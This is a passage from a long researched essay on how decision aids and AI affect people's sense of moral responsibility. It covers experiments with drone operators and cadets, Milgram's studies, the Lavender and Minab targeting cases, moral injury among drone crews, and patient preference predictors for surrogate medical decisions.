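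A designer could try to restore people's feeling of responsibility by leaving a second option on the screen for appearances, but Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. People seem to recognise some of them, because participants with one option rejected it only 22 times in about 700 decisions. But a button for an unsuitable action might be harder to recognise as a pseudo-choice. Participants with two options reported about as much responsibility as those with six, and they made worse decisions than those with one. A decoy could therefore restore the feeling of responsibility but remove the gain in safety.

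People's sense of responsibility was only loosely tied to their control. The crash in the last round was unavoidable, but people with two or more options still felt more responsible for it than people with one, so those who felt least responsible had the most accurate view of their role.

Other people can also blame someone for a choice even when that person had no real control over the outcome. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, extended the Zurich game by letting a player hand the decision to an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair splits. Players who acted selfishly through the intermediary were still punished less than those who did so directly. Recipients punished the intermediary more than they did when the first player had chosen directly, even though the intermediary could not have made the outcome fair. This extra punishment did not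 occur when the intermediary only triggered a random draw between the two splits.

Suppose a hospital's program greys out "continue treatment" for a man on a ventilator, so his doctor can only choose between withdrawing support today and withdrawing it on Friday. She would probably feel that she had decided something, and his family could name her in a complaint. But the decision that mattered, whether to continue treatment, was made before she opened the file.

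An alternative is to split the decisions between person and machine. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* tested this with 72 people in a simulated firefighting task, where an artificial agent made some decisions itself and passed others to its human partner. When the agent was less autonomous, people trusted its morals more, agreed with it more and had more meaningful human control.

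### Cadets and simulated drone strikes

The drone-delivery and die-roll experiments involved no decision to kill. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) simulated such decisions with 31 cadets at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, who were training to make them. The cadets played drone operators looking at a radar grid. If they left an enemy alone, five allies would die. If they attacked, the enemy would die, but 10, 20 or 30 nearby allies might die too, with a probability between 10% and 50% that depended on their distance.

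With 20 allies at a 20% risk, the expected loss from attacking was four, one fewer than from holding fire. With 30 allies at the same risk, it was six, so holding fire was better. Cadets worked with no advice, a gauge showing the risk, or a yes/no recommendation based on expected losses. They did not know how the system arrived at its recommendations.

After each block of trials, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 84 without advice, 72 with the gauge and 59 with the recommendation. But their decisions barely changed. They attacked in about 54% of the hard cases, and the level of assistance made no significant difference to attack rates. Across all trials, they took the option with the lower expected loss 94% of the time without advice and 96% with the recommendation, a difference that was also not significant.

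The cadets seem to have felt much less responsible without making worse decisions. But the study scored decisions by the same formula that produced the recommendations, so a cadet who simply followed them would have got a perfect score. The experiment therefore couldn't show how feeling less responsible would have affected decisions if the advice had been bad.

The team also tried to measure the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing things by one's own actions, without asking them about it. People tend to judge the gap between a deliberate action and its effect as shorter than it is. So the cadets estimated the time between their keypress and a tone, and the researchers expected the estimates to grow longer as the system did more. They found no such effect. Either the cadets had changed only how they described their responsibility, or the time estimates capture something else. Other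 studies have also found that the two measures disagree. In this one, only the ratings support the idea that machines weaken responsibility.

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in a follow-up, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, which tested 36 cadets and officers on decisions about strikes that also put civilians and infrastructure at risk. Felt responsibility averaged 75 when participants decided alone and 69 with AI advice. Having four seconds to decide instead of 15 lowered it by another two or three points, and slightly more in the morally difficult cases. The researchers had expected people in a hurry to rely more on the AI and to decide differently as a result, but the only effect on attack rates they report came from the type of situation.

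The groups were small and came from one academy, the cadets knew nobody would die, and a six-point drop on a 200-point scale might not matter in practice. Even so, felt responsibility fell in both studies among people who had chosen a military career, which makes it harder to dismiss the drone overseers' ratings as a quirk of online volunteers.

American cadets changed their decisions much more in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025). For three months, 62 cadets worked on military exercises with an assistant, a talking robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. They then chose, on a five-step scale, how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in a fictional war. Sacrificing all the civilians would cause about four million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the soldiers would cause six million.

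After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 49% of cadets with a robot assistant changed their answer, as did 48% of those with a human. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer the first time changed it again. About half of them returned to their original answer. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers just because someone asked them again. Still, the robot was about as persuasive as the human, and having a human adviser would not have kept cadets from changing their minds twice in a few minutes.

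### The person beside the machine may get more of the blame

People who feel less responsible for a choice can still be held responsible by others. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged a human who had taken part in a morally bad outcome with either an AI or another human as a teammate. They held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI. The paper describes this result as unexpected, since people are often quick to blame an algorithm when they can.

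Together with the cadets' ratings, this result suggests that a person who works with an AI may feel less responsible, while onlookers hold that person more responsible than they would if a colleague had shared the work. The two results come from different experiments with different participants, so nobody has shown both happening over a single decision. If they do happen together, operators will be less prepared for the blame they receive, which is close to the position of someone in a moral crumple zone.

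The wording used to describe an AI can also affect whom people blame for harm. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, describe a study by Petersen and Almor in which readers learned that an AI had contributed to harm. Some read that "Dr. AI advised" a course of action, and others read that people had used an AI system to advise. The phrasing changed whom readers held responsible, mainly among people with little experience of such systems. Lo Bue and colleagues think that language which makes the AI sound like a person may shift blame from developers and organisations to the user and the system. Hospitals might want to consider this before giving a prognosis program a human name.

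### How far the results carry

People who cheat in the die experiments know the true answer and want 25 cents, whereas a doctor treating a man on a ventilator doesn't know the right answer and may want the decision to be over. The experiments apply to her only if she has a reason she would be ashamed to state, for example that she favours withdrawal partly because the ward needs the bed. A vague request to a program could let her act on that reason without admitting it. If she is simply unsure what the patient would have wanted, we can learn little about her from the results on cheating.

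The small stakes could bias the results in either direction. People may be less careful with a few cents than with a life. But giving up 25 cents for a clear conscience is easy, and a doctor under real strain has far more to gain from handing over the decision. Köbis and colleagues note that the die task predicts some misconduct outside the laboratory, such as fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. In those cases, as in the die task, people know what the honest choice is.

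If discomfort makes people better deciders, it should do so by helping them catch wrong recommendations. The most serious gap is that neither the drone study nor the first Belgian study could test this. In the drone study the AI was right in every round that counted towards accuracy, and in the first Belgian study the recommendation always matched the scoring formula.

Other researchers have tested faulty advice on choices with lower moral stakes. Salatino and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which people screened X-rays of luggage, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per bag, and followed many of the aid's wrong recommendations. They also describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024) in which people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions and caught fewer of the aid's errors when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. Both experiments show that hurried people miss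 errors. To test whether people who feel the weight of a choice miss fewer, an experimenter would have to vary that feeling, hold the time constant, and make the aid wrong some of the time.

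## Targeting aids in war

*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, published in 2024 by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments on how people respond to worthless advice about killing, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. Participants played drone operators. They first saw photographs of civilians, including children, and of the wreckage a strike leaves behind. They then saw eight pictures for less than a second each, with a symbol marking each one as hostile or harmless. One picture reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire.

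The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, people changed their answers about 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. When it agreed, they became more confident, although random agreement gave them no reason to. According to the university's announcement, the researchers had told people that the robot could be wrong, but people's first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final answers only about half the time.

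Switching makes sense only if the adviser is more accurate than you are. If you and the adviser are each right 70% of the time and you disagree, you have no reason to prefer either answer. If the adviser is guessing at random, your first answer is still 70% likely to be right. But the participants didn't know how good the robot was and couldn't look at the picture again, whereas an intelligence analyst can often ask for a newer satellite photograph. The experiment shows that people who had just looked at photographs of civilians gave way to the robot more often than not, but because everyone saw those photographs, it cannot show whether a graver decision makes people resist bad advice.

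Later work suggests that military training does not stop people from deferring to advisers. The American cadets in the study by Tossell and colleagues often changed their answers to agree with a robot or human adviser. Experience with AI may help more. Also in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a study in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from an aid. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

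### The moral buffer

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who became an engineer, had offered an explanation twenty years earlier, based on what she called the moral buffer. A moral buffer is something in the equipment or the procedure that lets a person feel that the machine decided. Cummings introduced the idea in a 2004 paper on weapon controls and developed it in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006). She distinguishes it from Bandura's moral disengagement, which happens in a person's head and which the buffer makes easier.

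Cummings's main example is a missile that its operators can fire from more than a thousand miles away. Killing from a distance is much older than computers, and she cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman's claim that soldiers resist killing less the farther they are from the victim. She worried more about a change in timing. Strikes with older long-range missiles took months to plan, and nobody could redirect the missiles after launch. Operators could switch the newer ones to another target in flight within minutes. The months of planning had also given people time to raise doubts, and losing that time was a side effect of making the weapon more useful.

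Cummings also objects to the cheerful cartoon dog that served as the help feature in one military planning program, because she thinks it made planning deaths feel like a game. She considers the reply that mission planners are already under enough strain, but thinks making the task fun is the wrong way to relieve it. Nobody has shown that the dog changed a decision. Her argument is a hypothesis about design, and the evidence for it comes from elsewhere.

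Her second weapon example is better documented. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software classified incoming objects and chose which to attack, and the operators had ten seconds to veto its choice. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they had too little training. A Pentagon advisory board later concluded that the army had trained crews to trust the software, and it recommended giving operators more control.

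In the Patriot case it is hard to blame the operators' feelings. They were afraid of incoming missiles and may have felt the weight of the decision keenly, but ten seconds left them no time to judge. The design therefore removed that part of the burden and left the crews with the discomfort and the blame. The retargeted missile could do the reverse, since a person at a safe distance has time to think but little to remind her what is at stake.

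Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, so that nobody can assume someone else checked. She also cites a flight-simulator experiment in which Linda Skitka and colleagues told some participants that they would have to justify their performance. Those participants made fewer automation errors and did better overall, which suggests that having to answer for what they do can protect people's judgement even when they feel little dread.

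### What Milgram found about distance

Part of Cummings's case rests on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another man, the "learner", a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Cummings reports that 70% of volunteers refused when they could see the learner, and 35% when he was out of contact. Both figures match Milgram's results, but they come from opposite ends of a series of four arrangements, each with 40 volunteers.

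| Where the learner was | Volunteers who stopped before the last shock |
|---|---|
| In another room, pounding on the wall at 300 volts | 35% |
| In another room, with his protests audible | 37.5% |
| In the same room | 60% |
| In the same room, with the volunteer pressing his hand onto a shock plate | 70% |

In Milgram's experiments, 70% of volunteers stopped before 450 volts when they had to touch the victim, and 60% did when they could see him but did not touch him. In the first arrangement, every volunteer went to at least 300 volts.

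The series still supports Cummings, but surprisingly, hearing the man protest made almost no difference, and only having him in the room had a large effect. If that carries over to weapons, a written warning about civilians may have little effect on an operator who never sees them.

Two of Milgram's other variations resemble a targeting cell more closely. In one, the volunteer did a minor part of the job while somebody else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. In the other, the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, and only about a fifth of volunteers obeyed fully. Volunteers were more obedient when they were far from the victim or close to the authority, and an analyst who prepares a strike is usually far from the target and close to the commander.

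Later researchers have questioned how much the percentages mean. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) re-examined a questionnaire that Milgram had given his volunteers and found that those who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to stop. Some of the effect of distance may therefore come from disbelief, since it is easier to suspect a trick when the learner is behind a wall, whereas a missile officer has no such doubt. Nick Haslam and colleagues (2014) pooled the results of Milgram's variations and found that closeness to the learner did predict disobedience, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

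### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as a program that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people in the early weeks of the war. The officers reported spending about 20 seconds checking each target, mainly to make sure the person was a man. A commentary in Responsible Statecraft describes this review as laundering the algorithm's decisions. The officers also said the army had authorised killing up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

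According to the officers, the army had checked a sample and knew that the program was wrong about roughly 10% of the people it marked. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have caught hardly any of these errors, because a wrongly marked man would pass.

In The Guardian's own account, published the same day, one officer described trusting a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. "The machine did it coldly," the officer said. "And that made it easier." Another said that the human contributed nothing except a stamp of approval.

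The Israeli military denied to The Guardian that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently under international law.

Both sides agree that the database exists and that people approved the strikes. They disagree about whether the human review was meaningful, and the evidence on that point is testimony from six people whom Abraham found credible but whom outsiders cannot question. In December 2024, the New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, and the military acknowledged that its rules had changed. This makes the reported civilian threshold more credible but does not support the claim of 20-second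 reviews.

If the officers are right, Lavender removed nearly all of the work of judging and much of the discomfort, and the only human review of each man on the list lasted about 20 seconds. It is unclear whether any of the officers would ever have to answer for a decision about a particular man.

### The school at Minab

The American and Israeli campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. American planners used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. Senior officials said Maven helped them identify top-priority targets and choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI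 — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes, and that language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents for it.

On the first day, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts go as high as 175. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, though no court has ruled on it. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that an initial American military inquiry had found in early March that US forces were likely responsible.

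Accounts agree that the school became a target because its site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound and American databases still listed it that way. Chennamkulath (2026), summarising a Bloomberg investigation in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, writes that satellite images had for years shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. Officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry said that some analysts noticed the changes, but that the main targeting database was never corrected.

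Anonymous officials have given conflicting accounts of AI's part in the strike. In March, some told The New York Times (2026) that ordinary human error, not new technology, was probably the cause. Albergotti's sources agreed, and added that Maven's AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets, whereas this was a fixed site that analysts would have listed well before the war. By September, Bloomberg's sources were describing a larger role for AI. They said that Maven had included the site among the targets it recommended for the first day, and that some personnel at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had trusted its recommendations too much.

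These accounts are compatible if people made the original mistake and the software passed it on quickly and made it seem authoritative. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* similarly argues that human error is hard to separate from systems that shape how people process intelligence. But nobody outside the government can determine how much Maven mattered. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October, although investigators delivered them to Central Command in April, according to an official quoted in a CNN report carried by KEYT. The official said the delay was due to the need to look further into failures that went back years.

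A more burdened reviewer might still have missed the error. Albergotti reports that people normally look over each target again in the last day or two before a strike and flag anything odd for closer analysis. But a reviewer who sees an old label and has no older image to compare with the new one has little reason to suspect a mistake, however worried she is. Most of the people whose job was to supply the missing facts were gone. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site. In a letter that Rep. Crow's office (2026) released in October, members of Congress wrote that Central Command's civilian-harm staff had reportedly fallen from more than ten to one, and that a supporting centre had gone from over thirty to seven. ProPublica reported that the Trump administration had stalled a wider Pentagon plan to prevent civilian deaths the year before.

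The clearest loss at Minab was in the work of judging, and budget decisions caused some of that loss independently of software. Answerability has suffered too. According to the lawmakers, more than seven months after the strike the Pentagon had not publicly acknowledged responsibility, so the parents had no official explanation of why their children's school was on the target list.

### Is a human's approval enough?

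The Pentagon's public position is that people decide. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has confirmed that it uses AI but said humans make the final decisions on strikes, according to the moderator of the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final call at Minab. But a Pentagon memo from January apparently dropped a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). That requirement applied to weapons that pick their own targets, and Maven is not one of them.

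Even if Cooper's statement is true of every strike, it leaves open the more important question of what the person could have found out before approving the strike, and in how much time. The Patriot crews also had the final decision, but only ten seconds to veto. The Lavender reviewers had it too, by their own account, as did operators in the drone-delivery experiment when only one option remained on the screen.

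Congress heard that argument on 16 September 2026, at a hearing for which the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including speakers from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, and the philosopher Joe Chapa. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the same day that witnesses had told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions. These are critics' views, not findings about particular strikes. Feldstein later told O'Connor that these systems mainly serve to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with winning.

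Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes militaries using AI to help choose targets and weapons and to judge how many civilian casualties to accept. Legislation could put part of the burden of those decisions back on people. A July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would strengthen answerability by requiring the military to name the commander or operator responsible for each use of force. It would also strengthen judgement by requiring the military, for five years, to verify each target with a second source. At Minab, a second source would have helped only if it didn't rely on the same faulty records. Other sources did exist. Albergotti notes that even Iranian business listings included the school.

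Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, thinks that Western armies cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. He borrows a distinction from British targeting practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike could lawfully go ahead and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A program can help with much of the first question. The second involves allies, the local population and the purpose of the war, so a longer list of lawful targets doesn't answer it. On this view, a planner who approves hundreds of legal strikes a day may judge each strike without ever considering the campaign as a whole.

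Andrew Walker, a Christian ethicist, gives a different reason for keeping people in charge in National Review's *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* (2026). He accepts AI help with finding targets but thinks a person must authorise the killing, because an enemy is a morally responsible human being and "not simply a dataset". This argument rests on respect for the enemy, so it would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. But Walker's rule doesn't guarantee that respect, because an officer can authorise a killing by approving a name in 20 seconds, with hardly any thought for the man.

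### What else distance removes

The Lavender officer who found the machine's coldness a relief was comparing it with grieving soldiers, and the comparison has some merit. People near the fighting bring fear, anger and a wish for revenge to their decisions. A US Army mental health survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006 found that about one in ten admitted to hitting or kicking civilians, or damaging their property, when there was no need. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has used these figures to argue that machines without such emotions could behave better in war than people.

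Fear can distort perception as well. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, believing that it was descending to attack them when it was climbing. Cummings blames the display, which did not show how fast altitude was changing, so sailors had to work it out in their heads or on scratch paper during combat. The Navy's investigators also thought that stress had led the crew to misread the information in front of them. An analyst in another country, who was not under fire, might have noticed that the plane was climbing.

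Targeting mistakes predate AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The other, in Kabul in August 2021, killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops at the airport three days before, and the military expected another attack. The crew followed a car around the city for hours before the strike, yet the Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias, among other things. Fear of a second bombing seems to have pushed the crew towards the strike.

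Besides its calm, AI may offer a way to catch errors. Albergotti argues that software could have caught the Minab error by searching the internet or comparing satellite images over time, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope for automatic checks against services such as Google Maps. Central Command seems to agree. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that since the strike, the command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

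Accuracy figures are less encouraging, though they are old. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times. Vision systems have improved since, and recognising a vehicle through cloud is a different task from noticing that a building has become a school.

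The design of a targeting aid matters more than the average effect of such aids. A program that proposes targets and asks a person to object makes a strike the default, so a lapse of attention can kill people. A program that takes a target a person has proposed and searches for reasons to spare it gives her a new doubt to resolve before going ahead. If the software misses something, she is no worse off than she was without it, provided that she keeps checking as carefully as before. She may not, because a program that rarely objects can easily become a reason to stop looking. But a search tool that found a playground would add to the moral burden and, unlike Fisher's volunteer, would do so with a fact about the people on the ground.

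### Moral injury among drone crews

Distance may also fail to protect the person who kills from moral injury, which is lasting damage to the conscience from doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, contrasts it with post-traumatic stress disorder, which centres on fear and produces flashbacks and a strong startle response. Moral injury is marked more by guilt, shame and a loss of trust in other people.

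Drone crews are the obvious test, since they kill from thousands of miles away and face almost no danger. In 2014 Wayne Chappelle and colleagues published a survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, of whom 4.3% reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress severe enough to concern a clinician. That is well below the 10% to 18% usually reported for troops back from deployment, but the questionnaire would miss someone who felt ashamed without feeling afraid. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber had earlier compared the health records of 709 drone pilots and more than 5,000 pilots of crewed aircraft, and found similar rates of mental health diagnoses after adjusting for differences such as age. Health records are also biased, because a pilot who seeks help may lose permission to fly.

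Individual accounts show how drone crews can feel the burden of killing from a distance. Brandon Bryant, a former camera operator on Predator drones, told GQ in 2013 about watching on an infrared screen as a man bled to death and his body became the same colour as the ground. A bomber pilot would have been gone by then. Bryant was far away but could see the victim, unlike Milgram's volunteers when the learner was behind a wall. Chapa, a former Air Force officer who testified at the September hearing, has argued from interviews with drone crews that many of them treat killing as a grave matter.

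Some writers expect greater autonomy to relieve people of this burden. Alexander, a US Navy officer, quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who reasons that if machines bore the burden of killing, fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury. Scharre is uneasy about this because he also thinks someone ought to bear the burden. Alexander doubts the prediction. A company commander cannot control what each marine does on patrol but still feels responsible when one of them commits a crime. An operator who sends out an autonomous weapon may feel the same about what it does, particularly if she has worked with it for months and come to treat it as a teammate. Alexander presents this as a theoretical argument, and it is in tension with the finding that the Belgian cadets felt less responsible once a machine advised them.

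The cadets' ratings and moral injury may concern different moments. The cadets rated their responsibility straight after a block of simulated trials, when nobody had died. Moral injury can begin much later, when a person learns what a decision did. Planners who work through a list in Maven see far less of their targets than Bryant did, so approving a target may not trouble them much at the time. Within a week, whoever approved the site at Minab could have read the first reports that the building was a school and that the missiles were probably American.

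## Predicting a patient's wishes to relieve the family

The son of the man on the ventilator has to decide because he is next of kin, whereas officers who approve strikes have trained for the work and most chose it. If anyone deserves relief from the moral burden of a grave choice, he does. Relieving him might also be better for his father, because relatives often misjudge what patients want.

In many countries the son has to use substituted judgement, which means deciding as his father would have decided, not as he himself prefers or thinks best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a question and a rule. The question is what the patient would choose in his present condition if he could still choose, and the rule is to do that. To answer the question, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock suggested imagining that the patient miraculously woke for a few moments.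 If nobody can work out what he would say, the son decides according to his father's best interests.

### How often relatives get it wrong

Researchers test surrogates by describing illnesses to people who can still decide for themselves, asking which treatments they would accept, and having a relative guess the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs, found that surrogates guessed right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than other next of kin, and talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't make their guesses more accurate.

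Newer figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies of dementia and other cognitive impairment, gives a median accuracy of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners said. The share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. More than 80% of people thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but on three questions about medical treatment they averaged only about half a correct answer more than those who admitted to not knowing.

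A statistic can predict a patient's wishes better than someone who knows the patient. One question was whether people would want to forgo life-prolonging treatment if a stroke or accident left them unable to decide, with little hope of recovery. About 95% said they would. Their partners predicted their answers correctly only 81% of the time, partly because about one in ten said they had no idea. Guessing "forgo" for everybody would have been right about 95% of the time, but wrong for every person who wanted treatment to continue.

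Some of the errors come from surrogates' own preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own.

Deciding for a patient can also hurt the surrogate. Wendler and Rid's *Systematic Review* (2011) covers 40 studies of 2,854 surrogates. At least a third of surrogates suffered, most commonly from stress, guilt and doubt about whether they had decided correctly, according to Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate*. HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden* reports that the distress could last months or years. Nine of the 40 studies also reported benefits, such as satisfaction at having helped the patient. The factor that most often eased the burden was knowing which treatment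 the patient would have wanted.

In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) cite French research in which a third of intensive-care patients' relatives developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, including 82% of those who had made end-of-life decisions. Relatives who decide about life support are usually also losing someone, so not all of this distress comes from deciding. But comforting families without changing their task has had disappointing results. In one trial that Howard and colleagues describe, palliative-care teams held supportive meetings with the families of chronically ill intensive-care patients, but anxiety and depression did not fall, and symptoms of post-traumatic stress may have risen.

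### What happened when doctors decided

A more drastic form of relief is to take the decision away from the family. The surgeon Atul Gawande has written that when his own premature daughter was gravely ill, he wanted doctors he had never met to decide, because he could not bear the possibility of choosing wrongly. Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009), in *Tragic Choices*, studied parents in that position. They compared American hospitals, which asked parents to decide whether to withdraw an infant's life support, with French hospitals, where doctors decided and took the parents' consent for granted. (They call a choice tragic if it is painful even when the best option is clear, which is looser than saying that every option breaks a moral claim.)

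The researchers analysed interviews with nine American and ten French parents from a larger study of 75, contacted two to three months after their baby's death. American parents often talked about guilt. One said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." Another kept asking herself "what if", because her son would still have been alive if nobody had removed the ventilator. None of the French parents mentioned guilt. A French mother who worked as a nurse said she had no regrets about the decision because she hadn't made it.

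Both groups had mixed feelings about their role. Most American parents seemed satisfied to have taken part, but they also wished they had never had to choose. One French mother said she preferred the doctors to decide, but that they shouldn't be the only ones to say when to stop. Parents in both countries wanted full information.

Nineteen interviews cannot show that choosing caused the guilt. French parents also saw the same medical team more consistently, heard less about alternatives, and may already have trusted doctors more. Botti and colleagues therefore ran three experiments with students at Cornell University, who imagined being the parents of Julie, a premature baby with a brain haemorrhage. Julie would die if her ventilator was withdrawn, and if it was continued she had a 40% chance of dying and a 60% chance of surviving with severe brain damage.

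In the first experiment, 177 students either chose for Julie or read that the doctors had decided to withdraw treatment. Of the choosers, 71% also withdrew it, and the researchers compared only this group with the non-choosers. On a nine-point scale of negative feelings, choosers averaged 7.4 and non-choosers 6.6. But when the doctors had not described the option of continuing treatment, non-choosers averaged 7.5, so they felt no better than the choosers. Choosers disliked their position, rating it 1.6 out of nine, but they rated the idea of handing the choice to the doctors only 2.7.

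In the second experiment, the doctors continued treatment instead. Non-choosers again felt better than choosers, and this included non-choosers who would have withdrawn it. Their relief is therefore not evidence of whether the doctors decided well.

The third experiment added a sentence in which the doctors said that, in their opinion, the only thing left to do was withdraw the treatment. The table shows the average negative feeling in each group.

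| What the doctors told the parents | Parents chose withdrawal | Doctors chose withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| These are the options | 7.42 | 6.40 |
| These are the options, but there is nothing else to be done | 6.81 | 6.89 |

The extra sentence closed the gap between choosers and non-choosers. Botti and colleagues conclude that it relieved the choosers by making them feel less like the cause of the baby's death. But nearly half of the change came from non-choosers feeling worse, so the sentence may be less comforting than it first appears.

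The students had lost nobody, and the differences between groups were under about one point on a nine-point scale. A more basic problem with the comparison to the son is that Julie never had any wishes about her treatment, so her parents could not have used substituted judgement. The man on the ventilator did have wishes, and Howard and colleagues report that doctors are even worse than relatives at predicting patients' wishes. If the father's doctor decided, the son might feel better, but his father would be more likely to get treatment he didn't want.

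### How a preference predictor works

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler, who had reviewed the harm to surrogates, proposed a "patient preference predictor" that might help with both problems. Researchers would survey many people about traits such as age, sex, education and religion, and about which treatments they would accept in various medical situations. A statistical model would learn how the traits relate to the choices. When a patient could no longer speak, staff would enter his details, and the model would estimate how likely he was to want, say, another month on a ventilator. A preliminary version predicted patients' wishes about as well as surrogates did, even though it left out age.

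Critics objected that such a model has nothing to do with the man himself. It might predict correctly that a retired 78-year-old would refuse treatment, but for reasons that were not his. The tool's supporters responded by proposing a personalised version, which would further train a large language model on what the patient has written or what others have recorded about him, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to hypothetical choices. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a digital psychological twin. A doctor could describe the father's condition to the model and ask what he would want. The full version does not yet exist, and Rid and Wendler, who co-wrote the paper, are defending an idea they invented.

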